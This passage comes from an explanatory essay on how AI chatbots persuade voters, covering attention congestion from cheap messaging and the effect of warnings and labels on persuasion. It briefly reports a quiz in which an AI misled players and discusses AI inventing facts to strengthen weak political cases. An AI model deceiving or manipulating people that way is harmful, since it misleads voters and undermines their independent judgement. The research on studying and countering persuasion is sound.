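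Fixed party loyalty doesn't fully explain the difference, because Canadian and Polish voters also have parties and many still shifted. The ballot measure can't separate the effects of party loyalty and familiarity, because it was less familiar than the presidential candidates and also had no party label. Familiarity probably explains part of the difference between countries, but the stronger evidence for it is Broockman and Kalla's comparison of candidates within one election. A better test across countries would use identical instructions and include both famous and little-known candidates in each country.

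### Taking away the facts

Voters moved less when the AI gave them no facts, which shouldn't have made much difference if they simply followed their party. Lin and colleagues told some versions of the AI in Canada and Poland not to use facts, and the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after the AI argued for him without facts.

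Other changes to the Polish AI had less effect. Telling it not to personalise its arguments reduced the gap by less than two points, as did giving it no advice on how to persuade, and neither reduction was statistically significant.

The AI told to avoid facts was also told to avoid counterevidence, critical thinking and reasoned argument. One reviewer called the instruction "extremely lobotomizing". In a sample reply, the AI compared the economy to a garden and Carney to a skilled gardener. The experiment therefore shows that evidence and reasoning together persuade people more than metaphors and encouragement do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts.

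*Just the facts* found a similar result with conspiracy theories. Of the changes it tested, only a ban on evidence and reasoned argument made the AI clearly less persuasive. Among people who began above the midpoint of the belief scale, 16.5% ended below it after the standard conversation, compared with 5.7% under the ban.

### Hearing the other side

In real campaigns, opponents also respond. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* points out that voters outside experiments see many contrasting messages that compete for their attention.

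The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested such competition in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). In one experiment, participants read arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth. Earlier tests had identified these arguments as strong or weak. A strong argument in favour was that the plan would preserve open space, and a strong one against was that it would raise housing costs. A weak argument against was that ordinary voters lacked the knowledge to take part in planning.

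A strong argument moved opinion when people heard only one side. When they heard strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. When one side's argument was strong and the other's was weak, opinion generally moved toward the stronger side, and the weak argument sometimes pushed people further from the position it supported.

Opposing messages also cancel out in the averaging formula. Suppose the newcomer reads the leaflet in favour of the bus lane and then one from its opponents whose two facts would justify a rating of 0. Her rating is (2 × 40 + 2 × 80 + 2 × 0)/6, which is 40 again. But she now knows six facts instead of two, so another two-fact leaflet in favour would raise her rating by 10 points instead of 20. Competing messages can therefore make opinions firmer without changing them. This may help explain why Kalla and Broockman found almost no average effect of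 campaign contact late in general elections.

If both sides had equally good machines and reached the same people, much of their influence would cancel out, as with matched spending. In a Canadian experiment, one AI moved people 4.6 points towards Carney and the other moved them 5.2 points towards Poilievre. If those effects simply subtracted, someone who talked to both would move by only about half a point. No participant talked to both, so the experiment didn't test this.

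An AI facing human opponents would keep more of its effect. If opposing effects subtract from each other, a campaign with AI would gain about 4.6 points against one using Hackenburg and colleagues' elite debaters, compared with roughly 13 with no opposition.

If both sides had equally capable machines, the side with the stronger case might still win. An AI can find the best available argument for a bad policy, but Chong and Druckman's results suggest that argument would usually lose to a better one. Invented facts could make a weak case look strong, but Costello and colleagues' experiments with conspiracy theories suggest the effect might last only until the other side corrected them.

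A rival can also weaken a message by revealing who is behind it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a campaign chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points. They didn't leave the conversation early, so they seem to have listened but given the chatbot's arguments less weight. *Just the facts* found no detectable loss from a similar warning, though its data don't rule out a loss of up to about six points. People may be more suspicious of a campaign's chatbot than of a researcher's chatbot that offers evidence about a conspiracy theory.

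### What a better argument can change

Some people can't move further in the direction an argument pushes because they are already at the end of the scale. Lin and colleagues also asked Americans how likely they were to vote, and the median answer was already 100%. Among Harris supporters who were less than certain to vote, those who talked to the pro-Harris AI were 5.2 points more likely to vote afterward than those who talked to the pro-Trump one. Among those who were already certain, the difference was 0.5 points. For Trump supporters, the corresponding differences were 4.0 and 0.8 points.

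A persuader also can't teach people what they already know. If the bus-lane leaflet contained six new facts instead of two, the newcomer would move by 30 points instead of 20. The well-informed woman would move by 5.5 points instead of two, nearly three times as far. But if she already knew four of the six facts, she would move by only two points. A machine with access to every published fact about Trump can't give most American voters much new information that would change their overall judgement of him.

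Firm opinions are less of an obstacle when people know little about the subject or haven't heard a good answer to their objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that 48% of people who initially opposed a British policy position supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Firmness isn't an absolute barrier, since the better persuader converted more people.

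However, some of these opponents did not hold firm opinions. Someone who moved from 45 to 55 on the scale counted as a convert, as did someone who moved from 5 to 95. The positions also concerned policies rather than famous politicians, so the conversion rate is weak evidence of how many committed Trump or Harris supporters a machine could win over.

AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. AI still had an advantage with the better-informed participants, so even they had apparently not heard everything relevant about such policies.

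## What happens when a channel of persuasion becomes cheap?

When messages become cheaper to send, people receive more of them and become harder to reach. Email and telephone calls became much less useful to persuaders as a result, and AI could do the same to personal messages and conversations. An experiment with one persuader can't detect this loss, because audiences react to the combined messages of all senders.

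### The break-even response rate

It pays to send another message as long as the expected return is higher than the cost. The lowest response rate at which sending still pays is:

break-even response rate = cost per message ÷ value of a response

If a response is worth $10, the results are:

| Cost per message | Break-even response rate | Messages per response |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 5% | 20 |
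| 5 cents | 0.5% | 200 |
| 1 cent | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.1 cents | 0.01% | 10,000 |

A charity that spends 50 cents on each letter loses money if fewer than one person in 20 responds, so it has to choose its mailing list carefully. If each message costs a tenth of a cent, the charity can afford to bother 9,999 uninterested people to find one donor, because it doesn't pay for the time they spend deleting the message.

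When messages cost little to send, response rates can fall a long way before senders stop. In one AI texting campaign in 2026, 1.7% of voters replied. If a text cost one cent and a reply was worth $10, texting would remain profitable until the reply rate fell by 94%.

### How attention becomes congested

Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, treat a person's attention as a shared resource that senders can overuse, much as fishing fleets overfish a sea. In their model, a reader can't tell which messages are worthwhile until she opens them, so she opens some at random. An organisation writes to her only if:

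(messages opened ÷ messages sent) × gain if she opens the message > cost per message

Suppose a woman opens ten messages a month, and 1,000 organisations could write to her. The organisation with the most to offer would gain $5 if she opened its message, and the gain falls evenly across the others to zero. If a message costs 50 cents to send, about 91 organisations write to her, and she opens 11% of their messages. If it costs a tenth of a cent, about 980 write to her, and she opens 1%.

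The organisation with the most to offer is no better off. It saves nearly all its postage, but its message is now about a tenth as likely to be opened, so its expected profit is still five cents. Only organisations with less to offer gain from the lower price.

The woman may then open fewer messages if the average one is less interesting than before. If she opens five a month instead of ten, the best organisation's expected profit falls to 2.5 cents, half of what it earned when messages cost 500 times as much.

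In these conditions, a small charge for sending can lead people to open more messages, because it deters the senders who interest them least. Anderson and de Palma mention Bill Gates's suggestion to charge a penny or less for each email. *Competition for attention in the Information (overload) Age* (2012) presents a later model in which total advertising eventually stops growing but is still excessive.

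Real readers recognise a friend's name or a familiar charity, so they don't choose messages entirely at random, and some senders can escape the congestion that others cause.

### Mail, email, telephone calls and banners

Many messages go unread even when senders pay modest postage. In 2008 the lowest American rate for bulk mail was 13.1 cents an item, and 46% of bulk mail went unopened, according to Anderson and de Palma.

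Email removed nearly all of that cost. In spring 2008, a network of hijacked computers tried to send almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Computer scientists had infiltrated the network and could follow what happened:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Emails accepted by mail servers | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
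| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

Only one email in 12 million led to an attempted purchase, and filters probably did more than indifference to keep the rate that low. Mail servers turned away three-quarters of the emails, and spam filters then caught most of the rest. About one in 15,000 test messages sent to Gmail accounts reached the inbox, while a commercial filter let through about one in 760. If the commercial filter's rate had applied everywhere, about 455,000 emails would have reached an inbox, and 2.3% of them would have led to a visit. Nobody knows how many emails actually reached an inbox.

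Such a campaign could still be profitable. If each sale brought in $100, the 28 sales would have covered a sending cost of up to $8 per million emails. But the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimated in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that spam cost American businesses and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times what spammers and their merchants earned worldwide. Spam also created a multi-billion-dollar industry to fight it, as Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues note in *Click Trajectories*.

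The law had some effect on particular senders. In 2008 American regulators persuaded a court to freeze the assets of a group they held responsible for a third of all spam. But filters also protect people from senders whom no court can reach. Filters block some messages people would have wanted, so spam makes it harder for honest senders to reach people.

Since 2003, Americans have been able to refuse most sales calls by joining the national Do Not Call list, and Anderson and de Palma report that telemarketing declined dramatically afterwards. In their model, such a list is better than a complete ban because people who want calls can still get them, but too many people join because they don't consider what callers lose. Those who stay off the list may get even more calls if they are the people most likely to buy.

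The list does not cover opinion polls or political calls, so the law can't directly explain why the Pew Research Center's response rate for telephone surveys fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. People increasingly saw who was calling before they picked up, and many stopped answering unknown numbers. Pollsters probably lost respondents partly because of sales calls, although the spread of mobile phones also changed how people used the telephone.

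Filters and laws contributed much less to the decline in attention to banner advertisements. One of the first, which AT&T ran in 1994, is said to have drawn clicks from 44% of viewers. By the 2010s, a typical click rate was about 0.1% or lower. Advertisement blockers can't explain much of this drop, because click rates normally count only the advertisements that a page displays. But some early clicks came from curiosity about a new technology, and a banner can influence people who don't click on it.

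### Cover letters after ChatGPT

The best evidence of how people react when AI makes persuasive writing quick to produce comes from job applications. A cover letter tailored to the job used to take time to write, so it was a sign that the applicant was serious. AI models can now write one in seconds.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for small programming jobs on Freelancer.com, where each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal. They used an AI model to score how well each proposal was tailored to the job, then compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

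The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Most of the growth came from new applicants rather than existing ones applying more often, as one would expect if making applications easier draws in people who previously didn't bother. Employers paid attention to about 17 applications per job, up from 12, so an application's chance of being considered fell from roughly 41% to 27%. Other changes in the market may have contributed, since *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found no large jump in applications when the same website introduced its own AI writing tool.

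Employers also came to value tailored proposals less. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. By 2024, it helped only as much as a $15 cut.

Employers had good reason to change their minds. Before ChatGPT, applicants who wrote more tailored proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, largely because they had spent longer on the application, even though the average application took only about a minute and a half. Afterwards, tailoring no longer predicted good work. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge that time from the text.

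Cui and colleagues studied the tool's April 2023 introduction in more detail, using 5.8 million applications for two kinds of work. They measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job description. The table shows how much the link between tailoring and getting an employer's reply weakened.

| Group | Fall in the link |
|---|---|
| All letters | 52% |
| Letters written with the tool | 70% |
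| Letters written without the tool | 36% |
| Employers who had hired before | 51% |
| Employers who had not | 28% |

The decline began in the first month. Employers couldn't see who had used the tool, so they also discounted letters from people who hadn't. Some of those people may have used ChatGPT instead, so employers weren't necessarily wrong to discount their letters. But an applicant who still wrote every letter without AI almost certainly lost some of the benefit.

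Employers turned to evidence harder to fake. Applicants had reputation scores based on past reviews, and the link between these scores and getting a reply grew by 22%. This helps established workers at the expense of newcomers. Over the following months, Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or in wages, probably because reputation scores were an adequate substitute.

In Galdin and Silbert's more pessimistic simulation, where proposals reveal nothing about ability, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and employers may find other ways to judge applicants.

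Messages can also become more informative when they take less effort to write. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) asked 343 people to write job applications or business pitches in a field they knew and in one they didn't, with and without ChatGPT. Experienced employers and investors judged who had real expertise. When writers could use ChatGPT, the judges made 4% to 9% larger errors on average and were 6% to 9% more interested in costlier checks, such as background investigations. But their accuracy improved when the writers came from non-English-speaking countries, a group in which ChatGPT helped experts more than non-experts.

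Wright told Columbia Business School that the findings also apply to sales and politics. This seems right for messages that persuade by showing effort. A voter who gets a handwritten letter from a neighbour sees that somebody cares about the election, and the letter would lose that meaning if a machine could produce it.

An argument can more easily stay persuasive when it becomes easy to produce, because its strength doesn't depend on how long it took to write. If a shopkeeper learns that vans can still unload beside a new bus lane, the fact is just as useful to her when it comes from a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI persuades people best when it makes many factual claims. This effect could last if people are learning from those claims. But if they treat a long list of facts as a sign of careful research, they may learn to discount it, as employers did with tailored letters.

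### Early reactions to AI persuaders

People already dislike the idea of campaigning by AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name a political issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to contact people like them. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or a chatbot would hold the conversation, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

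On seven-point scales, people rated contact by a chatbot as 0.55 to 0.58 points less acceptable than contact by a person. They also rated the organisation behind it about half a point lower. But the difference in their willingness to take part was close to zero in both countries, and the data rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points.

People found outreach less acceptable when they were told its purpose was to persuade, and they felt a much greater threat to their freedom to hold their own opinions. The drop in acceptability was about as large as when a chatbot delivered the outreach.

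The chatbot also made people 0.4 to 0.5 points more inclined to avoid campaign contact in future. This is a form of congestion, because the campaign that uses the chatbot gets its conversation but later campaigns get fewer. However, participants were reacting to a description. They might be less willing to talk if a real message interrupted their evening, or they might enjoy the conversation and have a higher opinion of it afterwards.

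Suspicion can reduce persuasion even when people do talk. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, and ChatGPT argued for the view most academic economists share. Some participants first read that the model's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

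Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% interval 16% to 40%). The warning also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned the misconception from 34% to 22%. A milder warning without the photograph reduced persuasion nearly as much.

The warned participants stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more. Their resistance also had a downside, since the model had been instructed to be truthful and most of the people arguing with it were defending a view that economists reject. An opponent can make a chatbot less persuasive by calling it biased, without answering any of its arguments.

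A more general warning had a larger effect. In two experiments, Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The 3,208 participants then talked about politics with a model that usually argued against their view. The warning cut the average change in opinion by 48% (interval 37% to 60%). In one experiment, also telling some people which side the model would take added no detectable protection.

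The 48% reduction is only about two points on a 100-point scale, but it may understate the warning's effect on persuasion. The experiments had no neutral control conversation, so some of the change in opinion may have come from asking people twice. A warning wouldn't prevent that, so it would have removed more than 48% of the change caused by persuasion.

Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly. They seem to have become more careful about this kind of conversation without rejecting the technology. But they read the warning just before they talked to the model. Few campaigns would voluntarily show voters such a warning, and people who saw one every day might soon barely notice it.

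Labels that only reveal AI authorship seem to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy arguments worked almost as well when people knew an AI had written them. This is compatible with the results on warnings, because warnings, unlike labels, give people a reason to doubt the writer's motives. People may not care much whether a machine wrote an argument until they suspect someone is using it against them. The difference could also come from the format, since the label experiment used short written messages and the warnings came before conversations.

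### Channel, sender or style?

A persuader can escape some kinds of audience adaptation more easily than others. If audiences learn to distrust a style, such as long answers full of statistics, a machine can write differently. If they distrust a sender, other senders are unaffected. If they abandon the channel, everyone who uses it loses that audience, including people who never sent an unwanted message.

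The history of telephone calls suggests that people become wary of a whole channel when they can't tell unknown callers apart before answering. The response to cover letters seems more mixed. Employers gave less credit for a style, even to applicants who hadn't used the website's tool, and then relied more on what they knew about the sender, but they didn't stop reading letters altogether. The warning about political bias shows that people can also turn against a particular AI system, but nobody has yet shown how this affects their trust in other systems.

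People seem to adapt faster when they can easily notice that something has changed. Employers compared dozens of letters side by side, and those with hiring experience adapted most. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, players could discover that an AI had misled them, and the AI's advantage shrank within a few questions. A voter who talks to a chatbot once has nothing to compare the conversation with and may never find out that the chatbot's claims were false.

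That may be why people have shown little sign so far of becoming resistant to AI arguments. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, chatbots had about the same effect on immigration opinions in March 2025 as several newer models did later. But improvements in the models could have hidden some growth in resistance, and people who accept payment to talk to a chatbot aren't the ones most likely to be tired of it. People may also not need personal experience to become resistant. Employers who had never hired on Freelancer.com also began to discount tailored letters, perhaps because they had read about ChatGPT or had just received 60 polished applications.

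Losing people's attention would probably hurt a campaign more than suspicion among those who still listen. The warnings reduced persuasion by a quarter to a half, while response rates in older channels fell by much more. Suppose the reply rate to AI texts fell from 1.7% to 0.17%, and suspicion halved the effect on everyone who replied. The campaign would persuade a twentieth as many people as before. Restoring the reply rate would multiply that number by ten, while restoring trust would only double it.

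Congestion may also change who benefits from cheap AI. A little-known candidate has the most to gain while voters still answer messages from strangers. Once voters answer only senders they recognise, the advantage shifts to famous politicians, established organisations and people's own friends, much as it shifted to freelancers with good reviews.
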